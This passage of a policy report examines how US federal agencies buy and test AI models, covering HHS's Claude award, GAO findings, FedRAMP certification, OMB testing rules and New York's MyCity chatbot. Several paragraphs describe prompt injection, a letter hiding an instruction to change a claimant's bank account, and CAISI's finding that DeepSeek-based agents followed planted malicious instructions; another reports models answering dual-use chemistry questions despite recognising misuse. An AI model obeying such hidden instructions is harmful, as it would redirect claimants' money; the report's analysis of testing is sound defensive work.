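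Agencies also cannot legally avoid competition because they failed to plan ahead. Tillipman told FedScoop that if switching was too difficult or expensive, HHS had negotiated poorly despite warnings about dependence. The dates partly support this criticism. HHS had used Claude across its workforce since December 2025 and was preparing for a larger purchase by June 2026, yet it published the notice only twelve days before the existing discount was due to end. HHS did face an unusual planning problem, because the president had told agencies earlier in the year to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic announced its new government discount eight days after the notice, which reduced the risk of a sudden price increase but did not make the award competitive.

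HHS plans to replace the interim award with a multiple-award blanket purchase agreement for "Enterprise Frontier SI Models and Advanced Features". Under such an agreement, a department settles prices and terms with several vendors in advance, then places orders as needed. HHS could therefore choose between models again for each order, and the criteria for those orders may matter more than the criteria for joining. FedScoop could not establish whether the competition had begun. The October notice announced only an intention, and by early December there was no public report that HHS had signed the interim award or selected vendors for the larger agreement.

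M-25-22 did little to prevent this situation. OMB wants contracts to make switching affordable, but it doesn't prohibit sole-source awards, and the protections it suggests mainly concern data, code, models and prices. An agency whose staff had used Claude for ten months would still have to retrain them if it switched.

### What GAO found in thirteen purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers a wider range of agencies. GAO examined 13 purchases in depth at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible, along with senior staff at the Department of Commerce. The purchases included chatbots, military targeting and airport facial matching, and GAO warns that they do not represent all federal AI buying. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025,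 before M-25-22, so they can't show whether agencies comply with it, but they show which parts are likely to be difficult.

VA had a clear purpose for AI, which was to help assess veterans' benefit claims, but its officials told GAO that they had struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical expertise. They believed they needed experts during the selection to identify the vendors most able to speed up benefits. OMB's advice to form a team depends on the agency having such experts or being able to borrow them, but officials at all five agencies reported trouble getting access to them.

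The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft parts of local communities' plans for reducing damage from disasters. A new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one through GSA's Schedule. FEMA officials told GAO that this limited the AI terms they could include, and that they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool, but GAO gives no reason for the decision.

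FEMA's experience shows that two OMB policies can conflict. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies test products regularly, and in July 2025 OMB told agencies to consolidate more of their buying through GSA. If GSA's negotiated terms don't include testing, an agency in a hurry may have to choose between meeting its deadline and getting the right to test the product. GSA's new AI clause could help, depending on which orders include it.

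In its summary, GAO also says agencies are "encouraged" to test proposed products before award, but OMB wrote that they "must" do so to the greatest extent practicable. If Congress's auditors can read this qualified requirement as advice, a busy contracting office may well do the same.

Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI did not yet exist because AI services vary so much. GSA was repeatedly testing models for USAi, partly to find out whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. The military's Maven programme, which analyses images to identify potential targets, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. HHS's planned pilots follow the same approach. Testing this way costs more at the start, but it gives the agency evidence of how products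 perform on its own work before it depends on one vendor.

Staff who ran some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample argued that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm. That is plausible for a benefits chatbot too, since a good model with outdated documents will give outdated answers. Their argument supports testing the whole service, with the model and the agency's documents in place. It does not support buying on a vendor's reputation alone, because a weak model can still misread the right document.

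Agencies also did not record lessons that could have helped the next buyer. In January 2023, VA abandoned a system for detecting signs of suicide risk because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA staff found that a damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and GAO notes that FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months before retiring the tool.

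M-25-22 directs GSA to build a shared repository where agencies can exchange contract language and other lessons. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined had a policy requiring staff to collect lessons systematically, so it recommended that each adopt one. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Only the executive branch can use the repository, so the Household Benefits Administration may avoid repeating another agency's mistake without the public learning which products failed.

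### Purchases without a solicitation

Evaluation factors have no effect when an agency gets AI without a competition. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in local government, using the city interviews behind the researchers' earlier white paper. The interviews ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers asked employees, mostly from IT or innovation departments, to walk through an AI purchase and describe what made it difficult. They coded the transcripts for common themes and checked them against cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available.

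All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own. The cities generally bought AI under the same rules as other goods and services. Those rules include cost thresholds, below which staff can get a product without the usual checks. Price is a much worse guide to risk for AI than for stationery, because even a free chatbot can give wrong advice to thousands of residents. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities had begun to add AI-specific and ethical criteria to their purchasing, but staff can get a free or low-cost tool without applying them.

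Even when a city reviews a product, its staff may not be able to get the information they need. Employees said they knew less about the products than vendors did and had little leverage to ask for more information. This is a serious problem for performance-based buying, which relies on the buyer being able to question a vendor's claims.

The study does not measure what share of AI purchases avoid formal review. Johnson and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and introductions, partly because city employees were reluctant to speak openly to strangers. Their sample leans towards large cities and includes no vendors or residents. Smaller cities probably have fewer specialists to review AI, so the problem could be worse there, but these interviews can't establish that.

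Federal agencies have different rules and more staff, but they can also acquire AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of its buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer service chatbot as an extra. Officials told GAO they had not defined any requirement for a chatbot, so GSA had no stated need to guide a comparison of the chatbot's model with others.

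## What does FedRAMP check, and what does it leave out?

Much of the evidence behind an agency's authorization to operate comes from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, part of GSA. FedRAMP reviews the security of a commercial cloud service once, so that each agency doesn't have to start again, and lists the service in a public Marketplace. It does not check whether a model's answers are right. Congress put the program into law in 2022, and in July 2024 OMB told it to expand the Marketplace rapidly and automate its work, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*.

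FedRAMP called its approval an "authorization" until May 2026, when it switched to "certification". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people thought the old word meant that the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. Only an agency can accept that risk, and only for its own system.

### How an agency uses a certification

Suppose the Household Benefits Administration builds its chatbot on a certified service. The certification covers the vendor's cloud service, but the agency's system also includes its website, benefit documents, conversation records and perhaps the claims database. The agency decides how sensitive the whole system is, reads the vendor's security package, applies the vendor's recommended settings and assesses the parts it built itself. If satisfied, the security official signs an authorization to operate, and the agency sends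 FedRAMP a copy. GSA spares agencies some of this work when they access models through USAi.

FedRAMP (2026) also restricts what agencies can ask of a certified vendor. An agency may not require "additional information or materials" unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This saves vendors from answering the same security questions for dozens of agencies. The rule's title refers only to security requirements, so the rule probably doesn't stop an agency from asking for accuracy tests. But the text is broad enough to make a cautious official hesitate to ask for them.

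### Four classes and their controls

FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High impact levels, based on how much harm a security failure could do. It now uses four classes. For Classes B to D, the older assessment route, Rev5, lists security requirements called controls, such as limiting failed sign-in attempts or testing backups. These controls come from SP 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*.

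| Class | Old level | Intended services | Controls on the older route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | New entrants that plan to move up | No list; relies on an earlier outside assessment |
| B | Low | Small or lightly used | 155 |
| C | Moderate | Used across a whole agency | 322 |
| D | High | Critical to an agency's mission | 409 |

The descriptions of Classes B to D follow *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, and the numbers come from the lists of controls in the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June. Each list is one control shorter than in 2023 because FedRAMP replaced the requirement for a formal plan to fix known weaknesses with a request that vendors list the weaknesses they have accepted.

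The lists include no controls from the catalogue's family on processing personal information, so the Household Benefits Administration has to address privacy law separately. FedRAMP has also removed most of the specific values it used to set within the controls. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes vendors as largely defining and justifying their own security methods. Two Class C services can therefore protect data quite differently, and the agency has to read each service's package to find out how.

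### The older route

On the older route, a vendor usually needs an agency to sponsor it. The vendor writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control. An independent assessor then writes a test plan, runs the tests and reports the results. If the sponsoring agency accepts the remaining risk, it signs its own authorization-to-operate letter and sends it to FedRAMP, which reviews the evidence and decides whether other agencies can rely on it. The 2026 rules replace the long Word and Excel documents with structured data files but keep the sponsor and the assessor.

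Ignyte, a compliance software company, estimates that the whole process takes more than 18 months. FedRAMP (2025) reported cutting its own final review to under 30 days, which suggests that vendors spend most of the time finding a sponsor, preparing evidence and being assessed. A newcomer has to persuade an agency to invest in a product that other agencies can't yet easily buy. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications on this route on 11 June 2027, though existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

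### The 20x route

FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, requires no sponsor. The vendor gets a Marketplace listing, then shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. The vendor demonstrates many of these with software that repeatedly checks its systems.

For Class C, the vendor must have at least two automated checks for each indicator and keep six months of results, although a new service can promise to collect them. Class B vendors should have one check per indicator, and Class D vendors will need four. The vendor submits a package containing an overview of the service, a record of its security decisions and a real or sample copy of the regular report it will send agencies. The vendor must have confirmed this package within the previous seven days, and an independent assessor must have finished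 an assessment within the previous three months. FedRAMP then reviews the submission and grants or refuses the certification.

The automated checks still need human judgment, because a badly designed check could pass every day without showing that the service is secure. After its Moderate-level pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when the assessor had examined the code behind the checks, but assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

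Class A requires much less. A vendor can rely on a recent SOC 2 Type II report, which is a private-sector audit of security practices. A new independent assessment is optional. FedRAMP advises agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the vendor is seeking a higher class.

Ignyte estimates that 20x takes about three months, and the few available dates roughly fit. FedRAMP opened the Moderate pilot on 18 November 2025 and granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026. It opened Class B and C applications to everyone on 31 August 2026, and EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) dates the first full Class C certification to 28 October. These periods leave out the vendors' earlier preparation, so the total time was probably longer.

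### The priority lane for AI

The Biden administration had planned for FedRAMP to review some generative AI products ahead of others. FedRAMP's draft scheme would have given priority to at most three products for each type of capability, but FedRAMP removed it in January 2025 after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. According to GSA, the council of federal chief information officers asked for a new scheme on 12 August 2025. FedRAMP opened it six days later.

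The lane is for chatbots that federal workers will use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions:

- The product has business features such as single sign-on, user roles and usage analytics.
- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council of chief information officers recommends it.
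- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Schedule.
- The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Vendors in the lane get extra help and can submit outside the normal window. None of the conditions concerns the model's quality. ChatGPT Enterprise joined on 2 September 2025, with a plan to reach the Low level by early November.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports the FedRAMP status of the main AI products on 3 November 2026. The table also includes what Anthropic has disclosed about its two Claude products.

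| Product | Status | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C | Full 20x |
| ChatGPT | Class C | 20x pilot |
| Gemini for Government | Class B | 20x pilot |
| Claude Enterprise | In process | 20x |
| Claude for Government | High, now Class D | Older route |

FedRAMP's classes rank security evidence, so Gemini's lower class does not mean its model is worse than Perplexity's. The class does matter if the Household Benefits Administration's chatbot will look up people's claims, because a security official may want at least Class C for that.

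### When the model changes

A model can also reach an agency inside a cloud service that FedRAMP has already certified. Amazon, for example, can add a new version of Claude to Bedrock without having the service certified again. Vendors used to request approval for significant changes, but under the new rules they mostly notify their customers.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, provided the addition doesn't expose agencies' data to a new service. The vendor must notify agencies within ten business days after finishing the change. The notice explains the reason for the change, its effect on customers and any new security risks, but it doesn't have to include a test of the new model's answers. Replacing an old version of a model with a new one probably also counts as adaptive, since FedRAMP lists like-for-like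 replacement of components in that category.

A change is "transformative" if, for example, a new AI feature sends agency data to another company or trains a model on it. The vendor must announce its plans for such a change at least 30 business days ahead and confirm them at least 10 business days ahead. The vendor decides which category a change belongs to and keeps records that FedRAMP can inspect. Whichever category applies, the certification continues and agencies don't vote on the change, though an agency can withdraw its own authorization to operate. These rules already apply to new 20x certifications and will apply to all existing certifications from January 2027.

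FedRAMP (2026) defends the system as a way for government to get "the latest capabilities without undue delay", a reasonable aim when developers release models every few months. But if the chatbot automatically uses the newest version, claimants could get different answers about rent support for two weeks before the agency hears about the change. The agency can reduce this risk by staying on one model version, if the host allows it, and repeating its own tests before switching to another.

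Since 2 November 2026, each FedRAMP Marketplace page has also listed the third-party resources in a service and how the vendor uses them. An agency buying a finished chatbot might learn from this list whose model it runs on. OMB's purchasing rules don't explicitly require the vendor to disclose that.

### Security without accuracy

FedRAMP's controls cover who can sign in, how a vendor encrypts sensitive data, what it logs, how it finds and repairs weaknesses, and how it reports incidents. These controls matter for a benefits chatbot because a stolen record of conversations could reveal people's debts, illnesses and addresses.

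But none of the controls is specific to AI. A service could meet every control on its list even if its chatbot wrongly told all claimants with part-time jobs that they don't qualify for heating support, gave abusive answers, or gave consistently worse answers to Spanish speakers. The Class C and D lists do include "red team exercises", but in the NIST catalogue these are simulated attacks on an organisation's systems, and FedRAMP doesn't require the attackers to try to get harmful answers from a model.

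FedRAMP also doesn't test whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, will follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Suppose the chatbot can update a claimant's bank details, and someone uploads a letter with a hidden instruction to change the account number. Good access controls limit which records the chatbot can reach, and logs help staff trace what happened, but neither shows whether the model will follow the instruction.

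NIST has begun to adapt its catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "control overlays", each of which selects and adjusts existing controls for one kind of system. The proposal covered generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. FedRAMP's certification rules don't require vendors to use the overlays. Adopting them could close part of the gap for agents, but they are about security, so an agency would still have to check for itself whether the chatbot gets the benefit rules right.

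### Does FedRAMP decide who can compete?

Critics can argue that FedRAMP decides the market, because a vendor waiting years for approval can't compete with one that already has it. The old system certainly kept the number of services low. FedRAMP (2025) received 26 entries for its first 20x pilot, more than its former authorization board had processed in its last four years. The Moderate pilot was narrower, as FedRAMP (2025) limited it to ten general participants, and the AI lane favoured companies that large agencies already wanted.

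But the dates don't support the claim for the biggest AI developers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini joined the Schedule about two weeks before the AI lane opened, and agencies were ordering AI tools at OneGov prices long before the first full Class C certification under 20x in late October 2026. Perplexity received that certification, and its Marketplace listing showed three agency authorizations at the time. The president, not FedRAMP, made the most drastic exclusion of 2026 when he instructed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

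These developers could enter the market early partly because they had pilot approvals or could sell through clouds that FedRAMP had already approved. Smaller companies have fewer such options, and the ones that gave up don't appear in any list of certification dates. Others find a partner. *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Vannevar, which makes AI tools for homeland security, reached the High level in June 2026 through Knox Systems. Nearly 100 products had started the 20x process by November 2026, so the barrier for newcomers may be falling.

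When agencies choose among the large developers, certification probably affects which version of a product they buy, and from which cloud, more than whose model they use. For example, an agency that wants Claude for sensitive work can buy Claude for Government now or wait for Claude Enterprise to finish certification.

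## What testing must come before the public uses a model?

FedRAMP leaves it to the agency to check whether a chatbot's answers are right. How much the agency must test depends mainly on whether the AI's use is "high-impact". In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), ordered agencies to test AI for high-impact uses before deployment and asked for much less otherwise. The memorandum covers AI that agencies build or buy. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant misled by an untested chatbot probably couldn't use it to sue the agency.

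### Which uses are high-impact?

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
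- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

The label applies to how a model is used, so the same model can draft a newsletter without special testing but need the full set of tests to rank benefit claims. A use can still carry the label even if a person approves each decision.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The category most relevant to a benefits office covers people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, decisions on their requests, checks on continued eligibility, and fraud detection. An official who believes a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination.

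OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risks of AI, preferably those accountable for its results. These officials know the service best, but they may also want to launch the chatbot, and they could end up writing the case for exempting it. In 2025, FedScoop reviewed agencies' plans for complying with the memorandum, some of which set up a more elaborate process for making the decision than others.

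The words "principal basis" give agencies a lot of discretion. In the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who found that many agencies justified this by saying that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. She considers the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she thinks is much easier to answer.

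Biden-era rules classed a use as risky if AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see what the newer, narrower wording changed. Of the uses agencies had labeled risky under the old rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another eight uses gained the label. The new wording therefore didn't change how most of the matched uses were labeled, though this comparison can't include new systems or ones that agencies renamed.

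Hiring shows how loosely an agency can interpret the definition of high-impact AI. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies in August that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person actually evaluates the applicants, but they are harder to reconcile if a manager with 500 applications reads only the 20 that the AI ranked highest.

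### Does the benefits chatbot count?

Whether the Household Benefits Administration's chatbot is high-impact depends on what it does. If it decides claims, or recommends decisions that caseworkers normally follow, it is high-impact. If people must show through the chatbot that they qualify before they can open the application form, it affects their ability to apply, so OMB presumes it is high-impact.

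A chatbot that only explains the rules could fall outside the testing requirement. Suppose it wrongly tells a woman with a part-time job that she can't get heating support, so she doesn't apply. OMB's presumption concerns an "agency decision or action", and the decision not to apply was hers, not the agency's. However, the general definition refers to "decisions or actions" without saying whose, and OMB acknowledges elsewhere in the memorandum that AI can create risks even when nobody notices that a decision took place. A cautious chief AI officer could therefore include the chatbot, and should, because the woman loses the same money as someone whose claim the agency wrongly refuses and gets no refusal letter to appeal.

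The languages a chatbot offers could also affect how much testing it needs. OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when the conversation directly informs an agency decision. If a claimant describes her income in Spanish and the chatbot passes an English version to a caseworker, the translation could need full testing even if the rest of the service doesn't.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. The Household Benefits Administration could use this exemption to try the chatbot with 2,000 volunteers for two months. The exemption would be much harder to justify if the chatbot were open to all two million households, even if the agency labeled it a beta.

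If the chatbot is not high-impact, M-25-21 doesn't require a test before launch. The agency still has the weaker duty under M-25-22 to test products, as far as practicable, before buying them.

### The seven minimum practices

A high-impact use needs all seven of the practices below. The last column gives examples of how the benefits agency might carry them out.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Example for the chatbot |
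|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests and a plan for reducing risks, both reflecting expected real-world results | Ask real claimants' questions, including difficult cases, in English and Spanish |
| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data, costs, effects on rights and privacy, and plans for reassessment | Compare its error rate with that of the telephone helpline |
| Monitoring | Continuing tests and human review, where feasible | Check a sample of conversations every week |
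| Staff training | Regular training specific to the system | Teach helpline staff which mistakes the chatbot tends to make |
| Human oversight | Suitable supervision, with a fail-safe where practicable | Let staff switch off answers about eligibility |
| Remedies | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Have a caseworker recheck a disputed answer |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Put a "report a wrong answer" button beside each reply |

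The impact assessment includes an independent review, but the reviewer works for the same agency and is only required not to have helped develop the system. The person accepting the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign the assessment. In January 2026, GAO found that agencies still needed more direction from OMB on privacy, and warned that without it they were more likely to disclose sensitive data through AI.

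An agency that buys a model usually can't inspect its code or training data. OMB tells the agency to either send the service questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The first method is better for a benefits chatbot because the agency doesn't have to give the vendor its test questions.

As in M-25-22, OMB sets no minimum number of test questions and no pass mark. Suppose the Household Benefits Administration asks 300 questions and gets no seriously harmful answers. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as 1%. With five million questions a year, that could mean 50,000 seriously harmful answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 test questions with no failures, and they would have to resemble the questions claimants ask.

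The agency must also plan to reassess the system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing the model could easily be such a change, but the agency may not know until it repeats its tests. Under FedRAMP's rules, it might learn about the new model only after the vendor has switched to it.

An agency's chief AI officer, and nobody else in the agency, can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid.

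OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. Agencies can leave some systems out of their public inventories, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must still publish how many of the omitted systems have waivers and how many practices each waiver covers.

### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

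Agencies had until the same date, a year after the memorandum, to document that they followed the practices. They had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes widely varying responses from 28 agencies.

VA completed the risk-management entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Four others became exempt because VA moved them back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and monitoring was in development.

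Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Energy Department removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at its Oak Ridge laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These changes may be right, since an office assistant often isn't the principal basis for a decision. But an agency that removes the label around the deadline should explain what it learned about the system, because the change also removes the duty to test it.

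The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither posted updated inventories nor responded to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year and many of the practices dated to Biden-era rules from March 2024.

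Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, even though the department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system is easier than waiving a practice.

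OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies reported completing testing before deployment for only 45 of those 445, about 10%, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's file.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
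| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Not all of the other 400 uses broke the rules. OMB requires only fully deployed high-impact uses to answer these questions, and the 445 include many that agencies are still developing or piloting. VA accounts for 215 of the 445, and more than half of those were not fully deployed. Some agencies may also have finished tests without updating OMB's file.

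Brookings avoids the first problem by counting only deployed uses, but more than 85% of those still lacked some of the required information about reducing risks. A system falls into that group if even one answer is missing, so many of these systems may have been tested. Both counts also rely on agencies' own reports, and no government-wide audit appears to have checked the tests behind them.

The differences between agencies are also hard to explain by risk alone. HHS reported 447 uses of AI, more than any other agency, but classified only two as high-impact. The Social Security Administration classified nine of its 33 uses as high-impact. HHS does a lot of research and office work, but it also runs large health programmes, so two seems very low.

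### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City appears to have published no accuracy results before it launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023. The chatbot answered business owners' questions and only explained rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. City officials called it a pilot, but anyone could use it.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that New York City's chatbot was advising people to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It also said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans this discrimination. One Markup reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question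 all got the wrong one, so a tester who asked each question once could have missed the problem.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that the city had to use new technology in the real world to find its faults. The city strengthened the warnings on the page, including one saying that the answers were not legal advice. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced plans to shut it down to save money. He put its cost at about half a million dollars.

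The chatbot's mistakes about tips, cash and vouchers concerned basic rules for the people it was meant to help, and city lawyers could have written questions to test those rules in an afternoon. Adams was right that real users ask things testers don't expect, but a small pilot with business owners who knew the answers might be wrong would have produced real-world evidence with much less risk.

M-25-21 doesn't bind cities, and even if it did, it might not have required testing for MyCity. An official could have argued that MyCity wasn't high-impact because it made no decisions and processed no applications.

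### What CAISI tests

The federal government also has a central body that tests AI models, housed in the Commerce Department's NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name includes "Super Intelligence," which a September executive order made the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

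Developers work with CAISI voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave CAISI access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI mostly studies risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and has published some results. In September 2025, for example, it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model it tested from China's DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That kind of test is relevant to a benefits chatbot that can change people's bank details.

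Most of CAISI's work is further from public services. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemical procedures that could produce either useful or dangerous substances. CAISI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. These results could help the government judge a model's risks, but they don't show whether it understands heating support.

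CAISI became involved in procurement in March 2026, when GSA announced a partnership with it to improve the evaluation of models on USAi. CAISI would advise GSA on choosing and interpreting tests and help it try models on real federal work. The two would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA said this would reduce duplicated effort and costs, but it did not announce a minimum score or make CAISI's approval a condition of sale.

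No published federal buying rule appears to require a CAISI result before purchase. A vendor can join the Schedule, offer a OneGov discount and get FedRAMP certification without one. An agency could ask for CAISI's results in its own solicitation, but some models don't have any.

In July 2026, NIST also opened a separate platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models in selected areas using data that is not publicly available. This could give buyers scores from tests that are harder for developers to prepare for.

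### Does any law require testing of frontier models?

The most important federal action on testing in 2026 was the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump signed on 2 June. It covers frontier models, the most capable ones available, but doesn't require developers to have them tested before agencies use them. The law firm Skadden describes the framework as voluntary in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), and the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), finds no new mandatory regulations in it.

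The US executive order on AI is mainly about cyberattacks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A model whose abilities exceed a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to selected partners.

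An agency choosing a chatbot gets little from this process because the tests are secret and measure how well a model could attack computer systems. A model that is very poor at hacking could still misread the benefit rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework for developers in August but has not made it public.

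Congress doesn't appear to have set a test that a frontier model must pass before an agency uses it. The two statutes behind M-25-21, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, require OMB to issue guidance and agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

### Test every use, or test the model once?

The main arguments for central testing are skill and cost. Testing whether a model gives abusive answers, handles Spanish poorly or follows hidden instructions takes specialists, and GAO found that agencies struggle to get access to them. If forty agencies use the same model, they have little reason to each repeat those tests. A central team could also test a new version before most agencies notice it. M-25-21 already directs agencies to share and reuse assessments of AI performance, and to streamline approval of similar uses with similar risks.

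But many failures come from the service around the model. MyCity gave wrong answers about New York law, and general tests of the underlying model were unlikely to cover New York's rules on tips or vouchers. Only the Household Benefits Administration can check whether its chatbot applies this year's income limits or sends people in urgent need to a human.

Relying on one central tester also makes its independence more important, because political pressure on it could affect every agency that uses its results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the renamed CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the body's independence.

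In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres to assess models independently while government agencies keep the final decision, an arrangement modelled on FedRAMP. The proposal concerns cyber risks, but a similar arrangement could work for models used in public services. Independent assessments would add time and cost, though, and developers would have to give assessors access to each new model early enough for the results to be useful.

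Central testing is best suited to problems that a model would have at any agency, and each agency should test everything that depends on its own rules and users. For the benefits chatbot, a central team could test whether the model follows instructions hidden in an uploaded letter. The agency would then ask the finished service each of its own questions several times, and repeat this test whenever the model, the prompts or the benefit rules changed. At present, the agency can launch a chatbot without either kind of test if it considers the chatbot low-impact.

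## Can test scores tell an agency which model to choose?

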